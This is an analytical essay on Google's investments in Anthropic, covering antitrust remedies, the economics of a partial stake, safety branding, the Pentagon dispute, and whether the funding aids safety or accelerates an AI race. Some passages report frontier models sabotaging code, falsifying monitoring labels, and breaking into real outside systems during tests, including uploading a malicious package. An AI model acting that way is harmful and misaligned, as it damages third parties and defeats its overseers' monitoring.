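In February 2025, Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower its market value and seriously harm its ability to develop new products, as the law firm Mintz (2025) reported. Google could not have taken back the money it had already paid, but a large block of shares for sale would have pushed down the price at which Anthropic could raise more money, and Anthropic would have lost Google as a future investor.

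Anthropic also said that the restrictions would hand an "unjustified windfall" to its larger competitors, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's own Gemini, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Opposes Anthropic Request To Enter Google Antitrust Battle*. If that was right, Google's support for Anthropic was hurting Gemini, and that harm is the loss L in the break-even condition. But Anthropic was trying to keep Google as an investor, so it had reason to stress how much competition Google's investment made possible.

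The government dropped the demand on March 7, 2025. Evidence collected for the remedies hearing had shown that a ban on such investments could have "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", according to the Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). The department's lawyers still worried that Google would use its money to influence AI companies, so they asked instead for 30 days' notice before Google made a new investment in such a company or formed a new partnership with one, even if the deal was too small for the ordinary notice rules.

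Anthropic opposed this too. Mehta refused its request to take part in the hearing (Perlman 2025, *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix*). It then joined two technology trade groups in a written brief, arguing that without Google's investments, the AI frontier "would be dominated by only the largest tech giants", including Google (techpartner.news, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*).

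Mehta rejected the notice requirement in September 2025. He found that it did not fit the violation in the search case, because Google's illegal conduct had not involved buying a company or forming a joint venture. He did not decide whether Google's stake in Anthropic helped or harmed competition.

He issued the final judgment on December 5, 2025, and both sides appealed. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by August 2026, according to the *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026). The government was still filing briefs in late October.

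The timing of Google's investments somewhat supports the idea that legal risk limited their size. Google invested $1 billion in January 2025, while the government was asking the court to make it sell its stake. It promised up to $40 billion more in an agreement that the companies signed in March 2026, six months after Mehta's ruling, and announced in April. But Anthropic's need for money had also grown enormously, which alone could explain most of the increase. The 2025 investment also shows that the threat of a forced sale did not stop Google from buying.

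### How shares without votes can soften competition

A stake in a rival can weaken competition even if the investor has no influence over that company. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (O'Brien and Salop, 2000) distinguishes a financial interest, a claim on a company's profit, from control over its decisions. An investor with only a financial interest in a rival has less reason to compete hard, because its share of the rival's profit returns part of what it loses to that rival.

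Suppose Gemini loses a customer worth $100 in profit. If 30% of such customers go to Claude and Anthropic earns the same $100 on each, Anthropic gains $30 on average. Google's 13.7% stake entitles it to about $4.10 of that. Losing the customer therefore costs Google about $95.90 instead of $100.

In general, Google recovers s × d × π per lost customer, where s is Google's share of Anthropic, d is the fraction of lost customers who choose Claude, and π is Anthropic's profit on each customer it gains this way. This amount depends heavily on how closely the two products compete.

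| Lost Gemini customers who choose Claude | Recovered with a 13.7% stake | Recovered with full ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.37 | $10 |
| 30% | $4.11 | $30 |
| 60% | $8.22 | $60 |

The stake also gives Google a reason to raise Gemini's price. Each customer that Gemini keeps costs Google an extra $4.11, because Google gives up its share of what Anthropic might have earned from that customer. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and Claude's price stays the same, Google would profit most by passing on half of that cost, which would raise Gemini's price by about $2.05 per customer. Google would also have slightly less reason to spend money on improving Gemini.

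Full ownership would harm competition more. Google would recover the whole $30 and could also raise Claude's price to send customers to Gemini, which it can't do with non-voting shares. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so it still has a full incentive to take Gemini's customers.

The contracts between the two companies may soften competition as much as the shares do, since Google would earn fees on Claude sales through Google Cloud even if it owned no shares. Suppose each customer who switches to Claude spends $250 on it through Google Cloud. At the average fee of 16 cents per dollar reported by Reuters, Google receives $40. If 30% of the customers Google loses switch to Claude, that averages $12 per lost customer, before Google's own costs. If only a quarter of those who switch buy through Google Cloud, the average falls to $3, still close to what the stake returns.

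The British decision does not settle this concern, because the CMA asked whether Google could influence Anthropic, not whether a passive stake could weaken Google's own incentive to compete. The broader American merger guidelines of 2023 treat an investor's weaker incentive to compete as a separate problem from its influence over the other company and its access to confidential information.

*Partial Cross Ownership and Tacit Collusion* (Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel, 2006) shows that, under certain conditions, passive stakes can also help companies keep prices high without any agreement. An investor that starts a price war reduces the value of its shares in the rival, so it has less to gain from cutting prices first. This effect is most plausible in a market with a few stable competitors, unlike the AI market, where new developers have entered often and the best models have changed every few months.

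Evidence from real markets is disputed. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that overlapping ownership by large investment funds had raised American airfares by 3% to 7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and found no such effect. Both studies concern funds that own shares in several airlines, so they are only indirect evidence about a company that owns part of a competitor.

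Recovering about $4 of every $100 is too little to change how Google competes. Google formed a team in 2026 to catch up with Claude at coding, which suggests it still wants to compete. If Google raised Gemini's price, it could lose customers to OpenAI and other developers as well as to Anthropic. Softer competition is therefore a very weak reason for Google to have spent $33 billion.

Google's funding may have increased competition. If its early money made Claude so good that Google had to cut Gemini's price by more than $2.05, customers were better off despite the stake. That is plausible for the $2 billion Google committed in 2023, when Anthropic was small.

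This argument is less plausible for the money Google invested in 2026. If other investors would have supplied the same money, Google's investment did not make Anthropic a stronger competitor, but Google still has slightly less incentive to compete. The purchase at the listing made little difference either way. It raised Google's stake by less than one percentage point, which adds 24 cents to what Google recovers from each lost customer in the example.

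### Whether Google benefits from visible rivals

Mehta's ruling on remedies is the best evidence that AI rivals helped Google in court. He wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". He found the generative AI market highly competitive, with many new entrants and plenty of capital, and listed Anthropic among the participants. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban its payments for search placement. He had other reasons for both decisions, but competition from AI strongly influenced how much he thought the court should intervene. Lima-Strong (2025) notes in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* that his description of the market echoed Google's own defense.

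Anthropic contributed little to this. Mehta's opinion named OpenAI 30 times, Perplexity 24 times and Anthropic six times, according to a CNBC count that Lima-Strong cites. OpenAI estimated that in December 2024 ChatGPT had about 85% of the American market, Gemini 7% and Claude 3%, and Mehta included the estimate in his findings. When Google argued in public that it faced strong competition, it pointed to two chatbots it had not needed to finance, ChatGPT and China's DeepSeek (Google's *DOJ’s sweeping remedies would harm America’s economy and technological leadership*).

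A competitor that Google partly owns is also weaker evidence of competition than an independent one. Mehta mentioned Google's investment in the paragraph where he described Anthropic.

The dates are another problem for this explanation. The trial on whether Google had broken the law took place in the autumn of 2023, and no witness said that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines. By the end of that October, Google had committed about $2.3 billion to Anthropic. Its executives are unlikely to have committed that much to support an argument that its own witnesses weren't yet making.

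So far, the stake has probably caused Google more legal trouble than it has prevented. It led to a British inquiry, an FTC study and a government demand that Google sell the stake. Anthropic defended Google in the search case, but mainly to protect Google's freedom to invest, which would not have needed protecting if Google had not invested.

Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple is the usual precedent for the idea that a dominant company might support a weak rival for appearances. Apple was losing money, and the Department of Justice was investigating Microsoft. That August, Microsoft bought $150 million of non-voting Apple stock and promised to keep making its Office software for the Macintosh for five years. Apple agreed to make Microsoft's Internet Explorer the default browser on the Macintosh, and the companies settled a patent dispute. Many observers suspected that Microsoft wanted to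 keep Apple alive so that Windows would still have a visible competitor.

If that was the plan, it failed, because the government brought a major antitrust case against Microsoft nine months later. In his 1999 findings, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson defined the market as operating systems for computers with Intel-compatible processors. That excluded the Macintosh, so Apple's survival did not reduce Microsoft's share. Jackson also found that Microsoft had threatened to cancel Office for the Macintosh to make Apple favor Internet Explorer. An appeals court ruled in 2001 that the browser arrangement with Apple had illegally helped protect Microsoft's monopoly.

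Microsoft's legal problem came from the conditions attached to its help and had little to do with the shares. Google's known terms are safer in this respect, because Anthropic can buy compute from Google's competitors and sell Claude through them. Anthropic also depended much less on Google to survive, because it could raise money elsewhere, even in 2023.

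## Reputation: whether the safety label matters to Google

Anthropic's reputation for taking AI risk seriously might itself be valuable to Google as an investor for several reasons, and different evidence would support each one.

| Possible reason | How it would work | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust among business customers | Cautious companies buy Claude, often through Google Cloud | Customers who name safety as a reason for their choice, or who pay more for Claude than for an equally capable model |
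| Goodwill with governments | Officials see Google as a responsible company | Officials who cite the partnership in Google's favor |
| Appeal to researchers | People worried about AI risk are readier to work at Google | Recruits who mention the stake, or fewer resignations on ethical grounds |
| Concern about AI risk among Google's leaders | They want a careful developer at the frontier for its own sake | Internal papers giving this reason, or terms that protect Anthropic's safety work at some cost to Google |

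An executive who worried about AI risk would want Anthropic to be careful even if no customer or official noticed, so this concern is not strictly about reputation.

### From shared values to price and performance

Safety was the main theme when Google announced the partnership in February 2023. Google Cloud (2023) introduced Anthropic as "an AI startup focused on safety and research". James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, said the partnership fitted the principles Google applied, which he described as "grounded in human values and safety". Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud spoke of "reliable and responsible AI".

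In November 2023, Kurian said in Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023) that the two companies "share the same values" about developing AI. The announcement also included a promise of "the highest standards of AI security and safety". It came a week after both companies attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

Google gave few details to support the promise. Under safety standards, it listed the summit, the two companies' work with the Frontier Model Forum, and their work with MLCommons, a non-profit group that produces data about AI systems. OpenAI and Microsoft had helped to found the Forum, so Google did not need a stake in Anthropic to work with Anthropic there. Under security, Google mostly described its own security products, which Anthropic had begun to use.

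Kurian also said that Google would draw on Anthropic's experience with safety techniques such as Constitutional AI, according to *Anthropic Cultivates Alternatives*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That would have helped Google technically as well as helping its image. But Anthropic had published Constitutional AI in 2022, so any developer could copy it without buying shares.

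When Anthropic placed its million-TPU order in October 2025, Google no longer emphasized safety. Kurian stressed value for money, and Google Cloud (2025) did not mention safety at all. Google Cloud (2026), which announced the next TPU order on April 6, did not mention it either. Google let Anthropic announce the $10 billion investment later that month, and Anthropic said the money would help expand its computing capacity, according to Reuters' *Google to invest up to $40 billion in AI rival Anthropic* (2026).

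The focus on chips does not explain why Google's later announcements left out safety, because the November 2023 announcement was also partly about chips and still put safety first. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon does not explain it either, because the dispute began months after the October 2025 announcement. Google may have stressed safety in 2023 because governments were worried about AI and Anthropic had few large customers to mention. That would be consistent with Google using the safety label for publicity while it was useful. But publicity would not explain most of the investment, since Google made about $30 billion of its $33 billion investment in 2026, after it had stopped mentioning safety in these announcements.

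### What Google's leaders thought

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the executive most likely to have cared about Anthropic's aims. In February 2025 he told Axios that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. When he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei appeared together at Davos in January 2026, both acknowledged a shared responsibility for how AI affects humanity, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*.

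Hassabis was also an angel investor in Anthropic, putting his own money into the young company, according to unnamed people cited in the Financial Times' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor*. This is good evidence that he thought well of the company, but it doesn't show why. He also backed Inflection AI and Ineffable Intelligence, which former DeepMind colleagues founded, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), so he may simply like to invest in talented researchers.

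Hassabis's worry about racing could count against the investment, because Google's money helps another strong competitor stay in the race. To support the investment despite that worry, he would need to believe that a careful developer at the frontier does more good than the extra competition does harm. Many people at Anthropic believe this. It is not public whether Hassabis does, or whether he had any say when Google's cloud division made the first investment in 2022.

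Pichai said on the Cheeky Pint podcast that the stake in Anthropic was a good use of spare money. Kurian, who was selling cloud services each time he spoke, first cited shared values, then price, and then, in April 2026, the many ways Google earns money from AI developers. Nobody outside Google can tell whether concern about AI risk influenced any of these men when the company approved the investment.

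### Google's other AI investments

Google does not require a safety label from the AI companies it finances. In 2023 it joined funding rounds for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; Runway, a video generation company; and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models. None of them made safety its main selling point. Google also sells compute without regard to the label. Kurian told Stratechery that most of the large AI labs use some part of Google's technology.

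These investments were tiny compared with $33 billion, however, and none went to a close rival of Gemini. Google's SpaceX shares now give it an interest in xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, but Google bought into SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX acquired xAI. In 2025 Alphabet also invested in Safe Superintelligence, a startup with safety in its name. That company uses TPUs, so Google's wish to sell chips could explain the investment equally well.

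There has been no clear case of a frontier developer that had Anthropic's prospects and needed Google's money but lacked a safety label, so there is no comparison to settle whether the label matters to Google. Google evidently does not require the label of every company it finances, but the label could still have tipped its choice toward Anthropic.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's limits on military use gave Google a chance to show how much it valued the safety label. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works* reports that in 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with several AI developers, including Anthropic and Google. The Pentagon then sought to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

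On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes.

Google was also at risk because Hegseth said that defense contractors would have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Google was a defense contractor as well as Anthropic's supplier and one of its largest shareholders. Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts thought the law did not support such a broad ban. Hegseth issued the formal determination on March 3, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, and Anthropic said that it covered only work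 on defense contracts.

Google read it the same way. On March 6 a spokesperson told CNBC that Anthropic's products "remain available through our platforms", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft To Continue Work With Blacklisted Anthropic On Non-Defense Projects*. Amazon and Microsoft gave similar assurances. All three companies commented through spokespeople and issued no public statements of their own, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*.

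Google signed its agreement to invest in Anthropic in March, committing $10 billion after the government had publicly turned against the company. The exact day is not public, so Google may have signed before or after March 26, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's favor.

That took some courage, but an investor with no interest in safety could have done the same. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports Anthropic's warning that the designation might cost it billions in lost business. Yet SiliconANGLE's *The Google-Anthropic partnership made trust the strategy behind a $30B run rate* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April. The Pentagon contract was worth less than 1% of that. Google also got the shares at a low price, so it could stand by Anthropic without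 giving up an attractive return.

Google's own dealings with the Pentagon are more revealing. On April 28, four days after Anthropic announced the investment, news broke that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work and "any lawful government purpose". According to Reuters, the contract states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google thus endorsed limits close to Anthropic's but did not insist on the power to enforce them.

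*Google allows Pentagon to use its AI in classified military work*, in The Straits Times, quotes a Google spokesperson calling the arrangement "a responsible approach to supporting national security". The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic and was looking for companies to replace it. The exclusion hurt Google as an Anthropic shareholder, but Google stood to gain as a supplier. Google's leaders had some reservations about military uses, and the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. But they did not follow Anthropic when doing so would have lost Google a customer.

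The dispute also casts doubt on whether the stake helps Google keep researchers. On April 27, hundreds of its AI researchers asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported in June that a Google director had resigned over the contracts. Two more researchers' departures drew attention to the contracts in October, according to *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026). Researchers with these objections care about what Google does with its own models. Google's money may even make it easier for them to leave, by helping a rival with stricter limits hire them.

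Anthropic has since won one case and lost another. On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a different law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but it ruled for the Pentagon because Anthropic builds safety restrictions into Claude and might use them to block work the Pentagon considered necessary.

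The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors who rely on Claude risk breaching their contracts, and some of these contractors may be Google Cloud customers. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, and Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) considered a rehearing likely.

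Google bought its latest $10 billion of shares while the adverse ruling was in force, so goodwill in Washington is very unlikely to have been the reason. By then Anthropic earned most of its revenue from customers the Pentagon's ban did not cover.

### Safety as a reason to buy Claude

Google could value Anthropic's reputation for safety without caring about AI risk. If that reputation makes businesses trust Claude more, Anthropic sells more and its shares are worth more. Even a small effect would matter to Google, whose stake is worth $147 billion at the offer price. If the reputation accounted for 5% of Anthropic's value (an invented figure), it would account for about $7 billion of that stake.

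Both companies use trust as a selling point. At Google's cloud conference in April 2026, Dan Rosenthal, Anthropic's head of cloud partnerships, said that customers could rely on "how we build safety into our models". Jim Anderson of Google Cloud, interviewed with him, talked about making AI less risky for customers by giving them a choice of technologies. The interview appeared on a channel that was a paid media partner of the conference, and it contains no evidence that anyone chose Claude for its safety.

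"Safety" also means something narrower to most businesses than it does to Anthropic's founders. A bank wants its data kept private and a model that behaves predictably, whether or not it worries about an AI catastrophe. Rosenthal himself said that coding was the fastest way into companies, where customers want better software, written faster. Claude's skill at coding probably accounts for more of its sales than Anthropic's views on AI risk do.

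If Anthropic's focus on safety matters to Google only because it helps sell Claude, it is one more reason to expect a good return. But caution and sales could conflict, for instance if Anthropic held back a profitable model because it seemed dangerous. An investor who wanted only the return would regret the delay, while one who feared the danger would welcome it.

Part of Google's financing depends on Anthropic's revenue, and no report of the agreements mentions a condition on safety work. Such a condition could exist, because Anthropic blacked out parts of the contracts it filed, but it would not help Google's reputation while it stayed secret.

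## Does Google's money strengthen safety-focused development?

Google may have invested for commercial reasons and still made AI development safer. The case that it did rests on five premises:

1. Important safety research needs frontier models.
2. Building those models takes capital on the scale that Google provides.
3. Google's money adds to what Anthropic would otherwise have had.
4. Anthropic turns extra resources into safety work or better practice across the industry.
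5. The gain exceeds the harm from a faster race to build powerful AI.

All five premises must be true of the same investment. Google invested its first $300 million and its last $10 billion in such different circumstances that a premise can be true of one but not the other.

### Whether safety research needs a frontier developer

Anthropic set out its strategy in *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023, a month after its partnership with Google became public. The document gives four reasons for studying the largest models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, including Constitutional AI and debate (in which models argue against each other before a judge), work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of it will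 probably have to come from studying them.

These are good reasons to want access to frontier models, but researchers can have access without building the models themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, helped with fraud and falsified labels used to monitor AI. Its researchers could evidently find dangerous behavior in models other companies had trained.

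Outsiders find it harder to study unreleased models and how a company trains them. METR, a Californian non-profit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research in 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's own safety researchers can use such evidence without waiting for permission to publish it.

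So some safety work needs a careful group inside a frontier developer, but that doesn't mean the world needed another frontier developer, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employed safety researchers. Anthropic's answer is that the developer itself has to put safety first. Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, found this unpersuasive, objecting in his notes on the 2023 statement that Anthropic had said nothing about the incentives of its founders, employees and funders, who would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate".

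Safety research on the most advanced models has come to require more capital over time. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, before Google invested, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By the end of that year it had raised only about $1 billion, including $300 million from Google. But Anthropic's founders had seen the compute used for the largest models grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer that stopped raising money would soon have been studying outdated systems. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill was $8.95 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Tom's Hardware estimated that two-thirds of that went to training, research and internal use, which would put the cost of staying at the frontier at about $6 billion for those six months.

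Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's cash at the end of June 2026 equalled 80% of all the capital it had ever raised. Unspent cash doesn't fund research of any kind, although it helps a company persuade suppliers to sign long compute contracts.

### What Anthropic would have had without Google

Google's money was hardest to replace in late 2022. Anthropic had raised more than $700 million, including $500 million from Alameda Research, the trading firm of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Alameda went bankrupt with FTX that November. Anthropic had already received the $500 million, but it could no longer raise money from its biggest backer, and the bankruptcy estate would have to sell a large block of Anthropic shares. Google's $300 million increased the total Anthropic had raised by roughly 40%.

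Within a year of Google's first investment, Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion. Without Google's investment, Anthropic might have had to train smaller models for some months or accept worse terms from another investor. Either could have mattered a great deal to a young company in a fast-moving field, but nobody can show that Anthropic would have failed.

By November 2026 the position had reversed. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that orders for Anthropic's public offering reached nearly seven times the number of shares available. Anthropic and its founders were then marketing 825 million shares, so investors had asked for up to about 5.8 billion. Even after Anthropic enlarged the offering, orders for some 4.8 billion shares went unfilled. Investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to get only part of their order. But if one in twenty of those unfilled shares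 had a genuine buyer at $83, other investors could have bought Google's 120 million shares twice over.

The money Google paid earlier in 2026 was probably replaceable too. Without it, Anthropic would have had more than $110 billion in cash and short-term investments. According to thezvi's account of the prospectus, the company also had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, so it was not relying on investors to pay its running costs.

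Compute was harder to replace than money, because an investor can transfer $10 billion in a day, while a new data center takes years to plan and build. Yet Anthropic found an alternative in SpaceX's AI business. Between May and October 2026, it signed agreements to rent Nvidia-based capacity from the business for up to $120.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times. Once SpaceX delivers all of it, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than twice the average annual minimum in its Google contract.

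Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply of compute at the end of 2025. Other customers were using much of the rest, so Anthropic would have had to outbid them for it. Epoch AI expects the top developers' share to grow, which would make a lost supplier harder to replace.

Without Google's TPUs, Anthropic would probably have grown more slowly and paid more for its compute. But Anthropic got these benefits mainly because Google was willing to sell it chips, and in 2025 Google agreed to supply up to a million TPUs without making an investment of similar size. Google's investment increased Anthropic's compute only if Google would otherwise have sold it less, which is most plausible for the agreements that the companies signed together in March 2026.

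### What Anthropic does with extra resources

The only figures Anthropic has published on how it divides its resources are for compute. In one week of July 2026, for example, 6% of its AI research compute went to safety. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company considered this figure conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Compute is also an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. Staff numbers would help, but the prospectus's total of about 5,300 employees doesn't show how many work on safety.

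If Anthropic spent another $1 billion on compute and divided it in the same way, about $667 million would go to research and development. Safety work would get $40 million of that, and capability work would get $627 million, nearly 16 times as much. The $40 million could pay for a lot of useful research, but the extra spending would make the world safer only if that research did more good than the capability work did harm.

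An extra billion dollars could be divided differently from the one-week average, and lack of money may not be what limits Anthropic's safety work. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of an exploratory safety project called "Moonshot R&D" from May 15 to September 30 to use the resources for a more urgent safety goal. It had tens of billions of dollars at the time, so it was probably short of skilled people. The Indian Express, citing the draft prospectus, reports that safety research competes with model development for researchers as well as for compute and money. Google's investment can relieve a shortage of compute much more easily than a shortage of experts.

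Some of Anthropic's safety work clearly benefits others. Besides the case studies, its researchers published a test in 2026 for blind spots in systems that monitor AI, and a way to confine dangerous knowledge to parts of a model that its developer can switch off. Any developer can use these results. Anthropic also supported state laws that require AI companies to publish their safety practices, and it now argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough.

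In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's new constitution*, which it uses to train its general-access models. The constitution explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas an earlier version mostly listed principles. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Outsiders can compare Claude's conduct with this standard, and other developers can copy the approach. The standard is evidence of what Anthropic wants from its models, but its value depends on how they behave.

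Their behavior later that year was worrying. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions.

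These incidents reflect badly on both the training and the test setup at Anthropic, which markets itself as careful. The constitution covers general-access models, so it may not have applied to every model involved. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta also broke into outside systems in 2026, so the incidents don't show that Anthropic is more careless than its rivals, but its extra attention to safety did not prevent the same kind of failure.

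Anthropic has also weakened its main safety promise. In the 2023 statement, it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards, and it did so later that year in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's third version, from February 2026, replaced the binding promise to halt with flexible frameworks and roadmaps that do not bind the company. SaferAI, an organization that rates AI developers, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and put it in the same "weak" category as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic still showed some restraint after dropping the binding promise, delaying the training of a powerful model over security concerns.

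The strongest evidence in Anthropic's favor is that it lets outsiders use inside information to criticize it. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. Anthropic then gave METR more access. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on expected models rather than current ones.

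Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several outside organizations inside its offices, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. If rivals have to match this, the practice could improve safety more than Anthropic's share of compute suggests. Hosting the evaluators would also cost very little compared with the billions Google has invested.

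### Whether Google DeepMind has followed

A safety-focused rival could improve Google's own conduct by setting a standard that Google has to meet. The best candidate for such a standard is the written safety policy. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both identify levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger protection.

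Anthropic's example probably helped, but governments were also pressing for such policies. The framework appeared days before an AI summit in Seoul, where Google and other companies promised to publish safety policies. OpenAI had issued a similar policy in December 2023 without owning any of Anthropic. Companies can evidently imitate a competitor's safety policy without investing in that competitor, so Google's investment matters here only to the extent that it kept Anthropic important enough to imitate.

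DeepMind had its own safety researchers before Anthropic existed. It has also taken part in pilot risk assessments with METR, as have OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. In September 2026 it supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, but so did OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. None of this distinguishes Google from developers with no stake in Anthropic. When copying Anthropic would have meant losing the Pentagon as a customer, Google agreed to a contract that endorsed similar limits but did not keep the power to enforce them.

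Anthropic's influence on Google has so far been much easier to see in how fast Google develops products than in its safety practice. Claude's commercial success led Google to rush to catch up in coding.

### The race objection

Anthropic acknowledged this danger in its 2023 statement, saying it must make every effort to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. Its founders had reason to worry, because several of them had helped discover scaling laws, which predict how models improve with more compute and data, and the same team led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Critics in the effective altruism movement, which took up AI risk early, argue that researchers from the safety community have been accelerating AI development ever since.

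METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors by themselves.) METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Its main public evidence is a combined benchmark score that has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

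METR attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Google's chips could still have contributed, because researchers also use compute to test ideas, which is separate from training compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in a LessWrong post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

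Tadepalli uses a model in which

progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work by both people and AI. Doubling compute alone makes progress about 37% faster, while doubling both compute and labor makes it twice as fast. Suppose, for illustration, that Google supplied a quarter of Anthropic's research compute. Anthropic's progress would have been about 12% slower if it could have replaced none of that compute, and 6% slower if it could have replaced half. On these assumptions, Google's chips contributed to the acceleration, but Anthropic would still have sped up a great deal without them.

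Speeding up Anthropic is harmful mainly if it speeds up the whole field or leaves less time to solve safety problems. Google's scramble to improve Gemini's coding is good evidence that Anthropic puts pressure on other developers, but OpenAI, Google and Meta would have competed anyway. Anthropic also tries to limit how much its methods help them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes its co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying the company redacted METR's evidence partly because it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, as McCandlish partly acknowledged by calling the information commercially sensitive.

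The safety gain and the harm from racing have to meet the same test of replaceability. Let A be the fraction of Google's contribution that nobody else would have supplied, S the safety benefit of what the whole contribution paid for, and H the harm. Google's effect is then

A × (S − H)

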